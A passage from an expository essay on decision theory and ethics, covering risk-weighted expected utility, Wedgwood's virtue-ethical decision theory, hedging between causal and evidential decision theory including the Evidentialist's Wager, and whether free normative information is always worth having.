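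Yet each patient gets only one draw, and if they all have r(p) = p², every one of them would refuse. The service must then either override a unanimous preference or accept a lower average than it could have had. Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that conflicts like this arise if people can rationally differ in their attitudes to risk. The service can already predict the results of both policies almost exactly, so more skill at handling uncertainty would not help. It has to decide whether large gains to 500 people justify leaving another 500 with nothing, and philosophers disagree about that even when there is no uncertainty.

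Rowe discusses a related distinction between the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. If Tessa gambles for Ann and loses, Ann goes blind, but she also had the chance of a cure. Suppose instead that one treatment is sure to cure one of two children and leave the other blind, while an alternative gives both partial sight. The children's utilities add up to 1.65 under the first treatment and 1.6 under the alternative. Harsanyi's observer, who gives the children equal weight, prefers the first treatment for the same reason as in Ann's case. Many people would see a difference between the cases, since one child now goes blind so that the other can be cured.

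### Decision theory and other moral theories

Independence and Harsanyi's condition create difficulties for people who care about fairness, and continuity creates one for people who believe in absolute prohibitions. Curing a headache is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than killing an innocent person. Continuity therefore implies that some chance of killing an innocent person, however small, is worth taking to cure a headache. Anyone who thinks that no such benefit could justify a risk of killing must reject the axiom. Most people do accept such a risk, since they are willing to drive to the pharmacy for headache medicine even though driving carries a small chance of killing someone.

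Colyvan, Cox and Steele raise a further doubt in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, which applies even where decision theory can accommodate a non-consequentialist view. A model might recommend the right acts and still misrepresent why people do them. One can predict the conduct of someone who never breaks a promise by attaching a large negative utility to every outcome that contains a broken one. But that person may think that having promised settles the matter, without weighing anything. The model leaves out this reason, even though it recommends the same acts.

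Wedgwood's *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* is an attempt to combine decision theory with a kind of ethics that consequentialists reject. He assigns values to acts rather than to their total consequences. An act can be more or less just, beneficent or prudent, and how just it is may depend on facts that the agent doesn't know. For each possible state of the world, Wedgwood measures how far an act falls short of each virtue. He weights each shortfall by the virtue's importance and by the probability of that state given the act, as Jeffrey did with outcomes. The sum of these weighted shortfalls is the act's expected vice, and the most virtuous act is the one with the lowest expected vice.

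Wedgwood applies this to a case from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill, a business rival, and using his body as a shield. She is 90 per cent sure that Bill ordered the attack. If he did, killing him does not violate his rights, but if he didn't, it is a grave injustice. If Alice had to minimise the expected wrongness of her act, she would have to let herself be killed, because that is certain not to be wrong. Wedgwood avoids this conclusion by counting prudence as a virtue.

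| | If Bill ordered the attack (90%) | If Bill is innocent (10%) | Expected vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice kills Bill | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice lets herself die | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Killing Bill has the lower expected vice, so Alice may do it. Wedgwood also lets people give the virtues different weights within reasonable limits. If Alice were saintly and gave prudence less weight, she could have more reason to sacrifice herself, but she would not be obliged to.

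Wedgwood's theory is not disguised consequentialism, because it can treat two acts differently even when their consequences are equally good. If Alice could prevent another person from committing a murder only by committing one herself, one innocent person would die either way, but she would commit an injustice only if she killed. But the theory's verdicts depend heavily on the numbers. With the figures in the table, killing Bill has an expected vice of 10 times the probability that he is innocent. That is less than 10 unless Alice is certain of his innocence, so on these figures she may kill a man she believes is almost certainly innocent. Wedgwood says that she may not kill Bill if she has little confidence that he ordered the attack, so the injustice must count for more. If killing an innocent Bill has a vice of 50, Alice may kill him only if the probability that he is innocent is no more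 than 20 per cent.

Wedgwood believes that theorists have found just one plausible way to be guided by probabilities, which is to consider the expectation of some kind of value. Buchak's formula is a rival, and it can give a different verdict about Bill. Suppose that Alice is 85 per cent sure of his guilt, and treat each degree of vice as a negative utility. Her expected vice from killing him is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so she may do it. With r(p) = p², killing him is worth

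−50 + 0.85² × 50 ≈ −13.9,

which is worse than −10, so she may not. Two people could agree about justice, prudence and the evidence against Bill, and still disagree about whether Alice may kill him.

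## Acting while unsure which decision theory is right

Suppose Tessa has read the arguments about risk and still can't decide whether to maximise expected utility or to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Treatment A, the gamble on a full cure for Ann, has the higher expected utility by 0.025. Treatment B, the sure partial cure, has the higher risk-weighted expected utility by 0.0625 when r(p) = p². Tessa already knows the odds, so more medical research would not help her. Her position is much like that of someone torn between two moral theories, and several philosophers think both people should choose by the same method. If they are right, that is some evidence that decision theory and ethics have the same standing.

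### Expected choiceworthiness

The method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. For each theory they take seriously, a person multiplies the option's choiceworthiness by their credence in the theory (the probability they assign to it), then adds up the results. They choose the option with the highest total.

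Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which they should do the most good and 0.6 in one on which they should favour their family.

| | Do the most good (0.4) | Favour family (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
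| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The winner should give to the charity, even though they think the other theory is more likely. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, they would follow the more probable theory and ignore the other. This seems reckless when the choice is far more serious according to the less probable theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rival rule also depends on how finely one divides theories. Someone undecided between hundreds of slightly different theories might follow one to which they give a credence of less than 1 per cent.

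MacAskill and Ord defend the method at length in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). Part of its appeal, as Makins explains, is that people use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather and about elections, so they would need a special reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

The same reasoning seems to apply to Tessa. If she has equal credence in the two rules about risk, treatment B is better by ½ × 0.0625 − ½ × 0.025 ≈ 0.019. She should choose treatment A only if her credence in expected utility is above 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.025), or about 71 per cent.

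### Hedging between CDT and EDT

MacAskill applied the method to CDT and EDT in a doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). The argument starts from two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box may contain the means to save a million lives. CDT recommends taking both boxes, but only to gain the gum, while EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, to save a million lives. In the second, the transparent box contains the means to save a million lives, and the opaque box may contain the means to save another million, plus the gum. EDT still recommends taking only the opaque box, but now just to gain the gum, while CDT recommends taking both, to save a million lives.

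MacAskill finds it obvious that one should take one box in the first version and both in the second. Neither CDT nor EDT gives both verdicts, but someone with some credence in each can reach both by following whichever theory has more at stake. Other people's intuitions seem to vary similarly. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when EDT's stakes were higher relative to CDT's.

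If intuitions already include this kind of hedging, they are weaker evidence for EDT than they appear. MacAskill values a million dollars about 100 times as much as a thousand, so with a perfect predictor, EDT favours one-boxing in the original problem 99 times as strongly as CDT favours two-boxing. A 2 per cent credence in EDT is then enough to make one-boxing the better choice. To compare the theories fairly, MacAskill changes the sums to $20 in the opaque box and $10 in the transparent one, so that each theory favours its own recommendation by $10. MacAskill, once a committed one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to take one box in this version and concludes that intuition supports only a small credence in EDT.

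DiGiovanni would object that verdicts about cases are not reasons. A different argument for hedging depends less on such verdicts. Suppose that the transparent box in Newcomb's problem is empty and nothing else changes. CDT is indifferent between taking both boxes and taking only the opaque one, because the empty box adds nothing. EDT strongly favours taking only the opaque box. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of CDT therefore has nothing to lose by taking one box and, if EDT is true, a great deal to gain. This is persuasive, but it shows only that a theory one thinks is probably false can break a tie, not that it can outweigh the theory that is probably true.

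Nozick had noticed this sensitivity to stakes in the 1990s, but he proposed that CDT and EDT are both legitimate and that each deserves a weight, which measures its force rather than its probability. MacAskill objects that nothing explains why the weights should have any particular values, whereas a person already has credences. Nozick's proposal might still appeal to someone who, like Spencer, doubts that any one theory is correct everywhere. It also allows large stakes to make up for a low weight, so a person could reach the same choices without thinking that one of the theories is false.

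### The wager

"The Evidentialist's Wager" concludes that an altruist should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues replace the money in Newcomb's problem with a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box contains one dose, and the opaque box contains ten or none. The predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and each dose saves a life.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly one life. Let c be the person's credence in EDT, and let S be the number of lives at stake under EDT for each life at stake under CDT. Taking one box has the higher expected choiceworthiness if

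c × S > (1 − c) × 1

c > 1 / (1 + S).

With S = 8.8, c must be above 10.2 per cent. So far, someone who is 95 per cent sure of CDT should take both boxes.

But many other people and perhaps aliens, now or in the future, may reason in similar ways and face similar choices. If so, taking one box is evidence that they will do the same. Suppose it makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to take one box. Under EDT, each of them then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the value of taking one box. With 1,037 such agents, the total is 8.8 + 1,037 × 0.088 ≈ 100. At stakes of 100 to 1, c only has to be above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

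Under CDT the stakes are still one life, because taking one box doesn't cause anyone elsewhere to do so. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of CDT therefore has to act against it once there are about a thousand weakly correlated agents. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length in the future. Their argument also applies to people who are unsure whether to accept CDT or FDT, since FDT too takes account of similar agents whom one's choice does not affect.

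### What the wager assumes about people and the world

If the boxes contained money that the person wanted for themselves, distant strangers' choices would add nothing to the stakes under EDT. They add to the stakes only if the person is an altruist who cares about strangers far away in space and time roughly as much as about those nearby. A doctor who gives absolute priority to the patients in front of her, for example, can ignore the 1,037 others.

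The wager also requires the correlation to be mostly positive. If some agents tend to take both boxes when the person takes one, their choices cancel out some of the good news. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people should expect others who resemble them to choose as they do, unless they have some reason to think they are unusual. They add that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the agents who choose as the person does and those who choose the opposite were exactly equal in number. This second point is weaker, because someone who had no idea which group was larger could expect the effects to cancel on average, even if they were sure that the groups differed in size. The wager therefore depends on the first reply, an inductive argument that is plausible for people who reason alike. If the opposite group were larger, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and its stakes could still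 determine what the person should do.

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of everyone. The copies then save infinitely many lives whichever boxes they take, so in ordinary arithmetic the totals are equal. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare expected value within larger and larger regions centred on the person choosing. One option is better than another if it has more expected value in every region beyond a certain size. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box grows without limit as the regions expand. Under CDT, the advantage of taking both boxes stays at one life, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour taking one box.

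The drawback of this rule is that moving the same people to different places can change which of two worlds is better, even if no one's welfare changes. Amanda Askell has shown that, given some plausible assumptions, avoiding this result leaves many infinite worlds impossible to compare. The infinite version of the wager is therefore less secure than the finite one.

### Whether the theories share a scale

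Expected choiceworthiness makes sense only if the theories' values can be put in the same units. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that moral theories generally provide no way to do this. He compares Totalism, which ranks worlds by total happiness, with Averagism, which ranks them by average happiness. Suppose a policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If Totalism's values are simply the totals and Averagism's are simply the averages, the policy raises the total by 6 billion times the present average but lowers the average by only half of itself. A person maximizing expected choiceworthiness would then have to be more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure of Averagism to reject the policy. Multiplying all of Averagism's values by a billion would lower this threshold, but nothing in either theory determines which multiple is correct.

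MacAskill and colleagues reply that CDT and EDT don't have this problem, because they disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life saved is worth the same under both, so we can compare 8.8 lives with one. Tessa can compare her two rules because they too start from the same utilities.

A critic might object that the common scale unfairly favours EDT, just as it would unfairly favour Totalism if we made the two moral theories agree about worlds with only one person. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which the scale favours CDT. The transparent box contains $10,000 for an effective charity, and the opaque box contains $20,000 or nothing. The person's evil twin faces the same problem with half the sums, will make the same choice, and will give the money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still better by $10,000.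 Under EDT, taking only the opaque box would be better by $19,800 − $10,200 = $9,600 without the twin, but the twin halves this to $4,800.

The answer rebuts the charge of rigging. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so they still expect EDT to determine most of an altruist's choices in practice where the theories conflict, but that expectation rests on an empirical belief. EDT doesn't distinguish between getting good news about strangers and saving them, so a defender of CDT who claimed that the news gives weaker reasons even if EDT is true would be describing a different theory.

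### When a tiny credence decides

If 10¹⁶ people each faced such a choice, with the same weak correlation, about 880 trillion lives would be at stake under EDT. A credence in EDT of one in 880 trillion would then be enough to require taking one box. Makins calls this effect swamping and points out that it has the same source as the method's sensitivity to stakes, which made the method attractive.

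One can exploit the effect by inventing theories, such as one on which people should act as if everybody similar to them were certain to do the opposite. This theory implies taking both boxes, and its stakes are about 100 times as high as EDT's, because it replaces a correlation of one percentage point with a perfect one in the other direction. Someone whose credence in it was more than about a hundredth of their credence in EDT should take both boxes after all. The best reply is that nobody has given any reason to believe this theory, whereas EDT has serious defenders. That is a good reason for a much lower credence in the invented theory, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be low enough.

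We could instead ignore very small credences or put an upper limit on utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with both. Any cut-off for small probabilities seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. A limit on utility implies that saving a person matters less if others have already been saved. But the finite wager doesn't always depend on tiny credences. A person with a 5 per cent credence in EDT needs only about 116 correlated agents, and no ordinary rule for ignoring small probabilities would exclude 5 per cent.

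The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* recommends the more drastic solution of giving EDT a credence of exactly zero, which would block even the infinite wager. The post's proposed problem is XOR Blackmail, in which EDT advises paying someone because the payment would be good news, although paying does not cause the good news. One commenter doubted that any decision theory would pass so strict a test and suggested restricting it to fair problems, but the author considers XOR Blackmail fair. However, the proposal treats a verdict about one case as certain, and few philosophical judgements deserve that much confidence.

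Makins's own solution to swamping is for a person who is unsure about morality to ask how much they would want an option if a given theory were true, not how much value the theory assigns to it. Makins argues that decision theory is about how people can best achieve their ends, so a rule for choosing under moral uncertainty has to take account of what they want. A theory with huge stakes then no longer determines the choice of a lottery winner who would care only moderately about doing the most good, even if that were what they ought to do. This doesn't help against the wager, because an altruist wants to save a thousand lives a thousand times as much as they want to save one.

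### The regress

To weight CDT and EDT by their probabilities is already to follow a principle about choosing under uncertainty, and people can disagree about that principle too. Even the dispute between the causal and evidential approaches comes back. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who has a credence of 51 per cent in EDT and faces boxes with these values, in millions of lives:

| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
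|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

On Sophie's present credences, taking both boxes is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, slightly less than taking one. But she regards the behaviour of typical people like herself as evidence about which theory is true. If she took both boxes, her credence in CDT would rise to 60 per cent, and taking both would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. A causal version of the hedging rule uses the first figure and recommends one box, while an evidential version uses the second and recommends both. People who follow the evidential version can expect to save fewer lives. MacAskill concludes that the hedging rule should be causal, and takes this as some evidence for CDT. He has also helped to argue that altruists should usually act on EDT.

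Sophie might also be unsure which hedging rule to follow. She would then need a rule for choosing between hedging rules, another for choosing between those rules, and so on. MacAskill replies that this regress would count equally against ordinary decision theory, which takes account of uncertainty about facts but ignores uncertainty about principles. He adds that rival rules often recommend the same act, so a person can stop at the level where they agree. Philip Trammell has proved that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rules converge as the levels get higher.

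The verdicts at successive levels of uncertainty don't always converge. MacAskill considers two rules, a neutral one that maximises expected choiceworthiness and a cautious one that first takes the square root of each option's advantage over the worst option. At every level, Sophie has credence 18/23 in the neutral rule and 5/23 in the cautious one. Suppose the neutral rule favours option A by 1 and the cautious rule favours option B by 4. One level up, the neutral rule favours B by 2/23, since 5/23 × 4 exceeds 18/23 × 1 by that amount. The cautious rule favours A by 8/23, the difference between 18/23 × √1 and 5/23 × √4. The rules' verdicts have swapped, but the ratio between their margins is still 1 to 4, so the verdicts will swap again at every further level. MacAskill accepts that there is then no fact about which option is most rational.

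Cases like this are contrived, and a theory of choice need not answer every one. My Favourite Theory, which doesn't hedge at all, is a more ordinary problem because someone might reasonably give it some credence. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. Their conclusion that altruists should generally follow EDT is therefore conditional on the claim that people should hedge between decision theories.

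### Whether to hedge against normative uncertainty at all

Some philosophers think people should hedge against uncertainty about facts but not against uncertainty about norms. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) contrasts two people who care only about their own welfare. Ricky is baking a cake and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains syrup and not arsenic. It would be irrational for him to use it. Bruce is choosing between visiting an art gallery and playing video games with friends, and he would enjoy the games more. He is almost sure, correctly, that refined pleasures are worth no more than others. Weatherson thinks there would be something perverse about Bruce going to the gallery only because art might turn out to be part of welfare. On his view, sensible people care about health, happiness and friendship, not about "welfare, whatever it is", and good people likewise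 care about others and not about rightness as such.

Elizabeth Harman argues that what people ought to do doesn't depend on their moral beliefs. If it did, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. In an example that Weatherson borrows from her, a father in the 1950s saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, and sincerely thinks this is right. He should feel guilty when he learns better, whereas a woman whose spouse falls ill after dinner at a reputable restaurant has nothing to feel guilty about. Hedden (2016) adds that anyone can in principle discover normative facts, while facts about the world may be impossible to discover even in principle.

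Decision theory seems to fall on the normative side of this division. A person in front of the boxes may know how accurate the predictor is and how it fills them, and still not know how many to take. The choice need not affect anyone else, since Weatherson classes Bruce's uncertainty as normative too. Hedden expects much of his argument to carry over to uncertainty about what is instrumentally rational. On this view, the person should do what the correct decision theory recommends, even if they have no good reason to believe that theory.

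Yet the arguments against hedging are weaker here than in ethics. Someone who hedges between CDT and EDT when choosing doses of medicine cares about the patients and is unsure only how that concern should guide the choice. A doctor who ends up with one dose because of a sincere mistake about decision theory seems more like the woman at the restaurant than like the father. People may be able to discover the right decision theory in principle, but the same is true of the answer to a difficult calculation, and an engineer who is unsure of that answer is still right to add a safety margin. Hedden's objection about scales hardly applies, because CDT and EDT value outcomes identically.

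The division is controversial even for ethics. Field argues in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* that the apparent asymmetry between the two kinds of uncertainty disappears when we look closely at cases like that of Jill and her three drugs. If Field is right, people should hedge in both subjects. That would be only weak evidence that ethics and decision theory have the same standing, because people also hedge against factual risks, such as arsenic poisoning. If Weatherson is right about ethics but people should still hedge between decision theories, the two subjects differ.

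Philosophers who hedge in ethics often distinguish what a person morally ought to do, which depends on the true moral theory, from what it is rational to do given their uncertainty. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what it is rational to do, so MacAskill and colleagues can't use this distinction to explain the sense in which someone ought to hedge between them. They suggest that we could count causal utilitarianism and evidential utilitarianism as different moral theories. An altruist who is unsure how many boxes to take would then be morally uncertain, and the distinction would apply again. This would make decision principles part of ethics, at least when other people's lives are at stake. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestion doesn't work for every case of uncertainty between CDT and EDT. For example, it wouldn't help someone who only wants the money in Newcomb's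 boxes.

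## Whether to learn the right decision theory before choosing

People hedge between decision theories because they don't know which one is right. If they could find out before choosing, it seems obvious that they should. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, tests this idea with the case of Rita, who can give up a sticker for an even chance of winning a coffee mug. She assigns a utility of 96 to the mug, 32 to keeping the sticker, and 0 to ending up with neither. Rita is sure that the correct rule is either expected utility or risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², and she thinks the two are equally likely. As before, the gamble is worth 48 under the first rule and 24 under the second, so she should take it only if expected utility is correct. Before she decides, an oracle offers to tell her for free which rule is correct.

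The best-known argument for accepting offers like this is a theorem about ordinary facts, such as how a coin has landed.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected utility can never expect to do worse by accepting free information before they choose. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

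Consider again the choice between a sure 40 and a coin toss that pays 96 on heads and 0 on tails. Someone who has to choose without seeing the coin should take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 48. If they can see the coin first, they will take the gamble on heads and the sure 40 on tails. Their expected utility is then

½ × 96 + ½ × 40 = 68,

so seeing the coin is worth 20.

The proof has several premises:

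- The person maximises expected utility, and is certain that they will still do so after learning the answer.
- They update by conditionalisation, which means that their new probability for any claim is their old probability for it given the answer.
- Exactly one of the possible answers is true, and that is the one they will learn.
- Learning is free, and it affects neither how likely each answer is nor how good the results of each act would be.

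Let P(e) be the probability of answer e, and let EU(a|e) be the expected utility of act a given that answer. Someone who chooses without the information has to pick a single act, a*, with an expected utility of

Σ P(e) EU(a*|e).

Someone who learns the answer first can pick the best act for each answer, which gives

Σ P(e) maxₐ EU(a|e).

For every answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as a*, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. It is larger if there is some chance of an answer that would make another act better than a*.

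The theorem concerns expected utility, so learning something can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and they go. But if it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. Before they know the weather, finding out whether it is raining is still worthwhile, because it raises their expected utility from 8 to ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8 ≈ 9.3.

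Some everyday cases violate the last premise. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if they don't know who the villain is. They should refuse a free summary of the plot, which is unsurprising because it would spoil the novel. The failures that matter for Rita are the ones where knowing the answer spoils nothing.

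### Looking inside the opaque box

Suppose that the person in Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor, who is 99 per cent accurate, has taken this into account. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes, because whatever they see, taking both will then be worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so they can expect only $11,000 if they look. If they don't look, they will take one box and can expect $990,000. A follower of EDT who cares only about money should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to see inside the box.

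A follower of CDT takes both boxes either way, so they see no harm in looking and would not pay to avoid it. A follower of FDT could look too, because they take only the opaque box even when they know what is in it. The disagreement is about the premise that learning doesn't affect how likely each answer is. Looking doesn't cause the box to be empty, so the premise is true if "affect" means "cause". But the decision to look is strong evidence that the box is empty, and followers of EDT take that into account.

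Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a version in which avoiding the information costs $1. They criticize EDT but don't consider this its worst case, because the payment stops the person's later self from making a choice that the person can already foresee and would like to prevent.

This excuse doesn't apply to their own case. Captors toss a coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90 per cent likely to be green after heads and 90 per cent likely to be red after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and then he forgets the round. John is certain that he always decides the same way. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he never pays, the chance of torture is 90 per cent. If he always pays,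 he may have rigged this red light earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails and the chance of torture is lower. According to EDT, he should therefore pay, although the coin has already landed and no later choice depends on whether he pays. The calculation relies on disputed assumptions about how to reason after memory loss, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge. If those assumptions are right, the case is more damaging to EDT than the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent looks inside the box.

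Pettigrew reports Michael Nielsen's 2024 proof that, within a large family of theories that includes EDT and several versions of CDT, only a particular form of CDT never favours refusing free information. Yet Schwarz describes a case in which a follower of CDT should refuse it. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if they had no evidence about the contents, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this gives the person a note naming the box with the dollar, and the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. The person is sure to get the dollar if they don't read the note, but if they read it they will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

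The two results conflict because they put different values on an uninformed choice. Nielsen's theorem uses the best box's expected utility at the moment of choosing. This is $0.50, since the person can't tell which box has the dollar, so the note seems worth reading. Schwarz uses what the person can expect to receive, which is $1 whichever box they take. Schwarz's figure seems the better guide to whether to read the note, and it means even followers of CDT can't always accept free information.

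### Caution as a reason not to know

No predictor is needed to make information unwelcome to followers of risk-weighted expected utility. In a gamble adapted from Russell, somebody tosses two coins. If the first lands tails, the gamble pays 32. If the first lands heads, the second decides between 96 and 0. The alternative is a sure 23. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth

0 + (¾)² × 32 + (¼)² × 64 = 18 + 4 = 22,

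so a follower of this rule takes the sure 23. Now suppose they can see the first coin before choosing. After tails, the gamble is certain to pay 32, which is better than 23. After heads, it is an even chance of 96 or 0, which is worth 24 and is also better than 23. They will take the gamble whatever they see. Looking at the coin therefore amounts to accepting a gamble that they now value at 22, and they should refuse to look.

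In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain failures of this kind by comparing Good's proof to a choice of taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income after tax can't do worse by giving each American state the tax system that is best for it. But if the government also cares about equality, the best system for each state may be bad for the country as a whole. Similarly, a person who sees the first coin will do what is best after heads and what is best after tails, but together these choices may leave a wider spread of results than they wanted. Expected utility theory rules this out through Independence, the same axiom that rules out Diamond's preference for tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney.

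Imprecise probabilities can have the same effect, as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele discussed in 2016. Pettigrew uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "yellow or black" has a two-thirds chance of winning £1 million. A bet on "yellow or red" has a chance somewhere between one-third and one. Someone who judges bets by their lowest possible chance of winning chooses "yellow or black". Suppose they can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, so they would lose nothing by having "yellow or red". If it isn't, they would switch to "yellow or red", because red has a chance of at least one-third and black might have none. Since they now think "yellow or red" is the worse bet, they should refuse to find out. According to Ahmed and Salow, some other theories of imprecise probabilities may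 still allow a weak version of Good's theorem.

Even people who maximise expected utility with precise probabilities may have reason not to look, if what they see is vague. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one place. A bet that the position is odd costs 60 cents and pays $1, and so does a bet that it is even. Before looking, the person thinks each bet is worth 50 cents and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they bet on even and lose, just as they bet on odd and lose when the position is even. The possible answers overlap, which violates the third premise. Some philosophers object that a person can always tell exactly what their evidence is, and could therefore work out that the hand is at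 the middle of the range. That may be right, but it is a controversial claim about perception.

Refusing free information seems strange, and Russell notes that Buchak herself calls it "somewhat unpalatable". Someone who would refuse it can also lose money to anyone who charges for keeping quiet. A defender can reply, as with the buyer who pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale, that each decision was the best one available at the time. Ahmed and Salow think that neither side has a decisive argument, but they reject the argument that Independence must be right because rational people want free evidence. Evidence that doesn't settle a question can move someone further from the truth. Expected utility theory implies that the benefits always make up for this danger, while a theory that allows extra caution may not. Anyone who assumes that free evidence is always welcome is therefore already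 taking a side between these theories.

### What the oracle's answer is worth

Asking the oracle gives Rita the same chances as the gamble with two coins. There is a half chance that she will learn that expected utility is correct and take the gamble, and a half chance that she will keep the sticker. She therefore has a quarter chance of 96, a quarter chance of 0 and a half chance of 32. The table shows what each option is worth under four rules.

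| | Gamble | Keep the sticker | Ask the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| Average of these two values | 36 | 32 | 31 |
| Average, with each rule assumed correct | 36 | 32 | 40 |

Both of the rules that Rita takes seriously imply that asking is worse than simply taking the gamble. If she hedges by averaging the values they assign, as she would to maximise expected choiceworthiness, asking is the worst option.

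Even if expected utility is correct, Good's theorem doesn't justify asking the oracle, because Rita isn't certain that she will follow expected utility afterward. For all she knows, the oracle will tell her to follow the other rule. By the standard of expected utility, asking gives her a 50% chance of keeping the sticker when she should have gambled.

Russell suggests that this standpoint is wrong for half of the possibilities. If the oracle reports that the risk-weighted rule is correct, it would be irrational for Rita to care how expected utility ranks her options. We could instead evaluate each possibility only by the rule that is correct in it. If expected utility is correct, asking leads her to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-weighted rule is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, more than the 36 she can get without asking.

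The difference between the two ways of averaging also affects MacAskill's argument that research in ethics is worth far more than people spend on it. In one of his examples, the head of a foundation can save 1.5 million people from malaria or spare a billion chickens from factory farming. She has a 99 per cent credence that sparing chickens has no value and a 1 per cent credence that sparing one is worth a tenth of a human life. Sparing the chickens is then worth 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million lives in expectation, so she should fight malaria. If she could learn the truth, she would have a 1 per cent chance of switching to the chickens and gaining the equivalent of 98.5 million lives, so learning it is worth 985,000 lives in expectation.

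In the case where chickens matter, this calculation includes their full value and leaves out the view that they are worthless. If the foundation's head instead averaged what each view implies about all the possibilities, asking would be worth 1.495 million lives, slightly less than the 1.5 million she can save without asking. This is because the view that chickens are worthless has 99 per cent of the weight, and on that view any money spent on them is wasted, even in the case where the view is false. MacAskill's calculation is more sensible, but it relies on the conditional averaging that Russell recommends.

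### What follows if norms are always worth learning

Russell proves that always valuing information about norms is equivalent to a principle about hedging. Under this principle, A is a better choice than B if every theory a person takes seriously ranks A at least as high as B, assuming that theory is correct, and at least one ranks A higher. Every theory the person takes seriously must therefore have some influence, if only to break ties, as EDT does for a follower of CDT when the transparent box is empty.

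Defenders of My Favourite Theory reject this, as do Weatherson and Harman, who oppose hedging against uncertainty about norms. If Russell is right, they can't also say that it is always worth finding out which norms are correct. Someone who accepts the principle still has to decide how much weight each theory deserves, which the proof doesn't determine.

Another of Russell's results is more surprising. It concerns Rico, who, like Rita, is unsure which of the same two rules is correct. He can take a sure 23 or a gamble whose payoff depends partly on which rule is correct. If expected utility is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-weighted rule is correct, it pays the same as the two-coin gamble. Rico can see how the first coin lands before he chooses.

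If expected utility is correct, it makes no difference which option Rico takes. If the risk-weighted rule is correct, the gamble is worth 22 before he sees the coin, which is less than the sure 23, and either 24 or 32 afterwards, which is more. The principle about ties therefore implies that he should prefer the sure 23 now and the gamble once he has seen the coin. Because he knows this, he should refuse to look at the coin.

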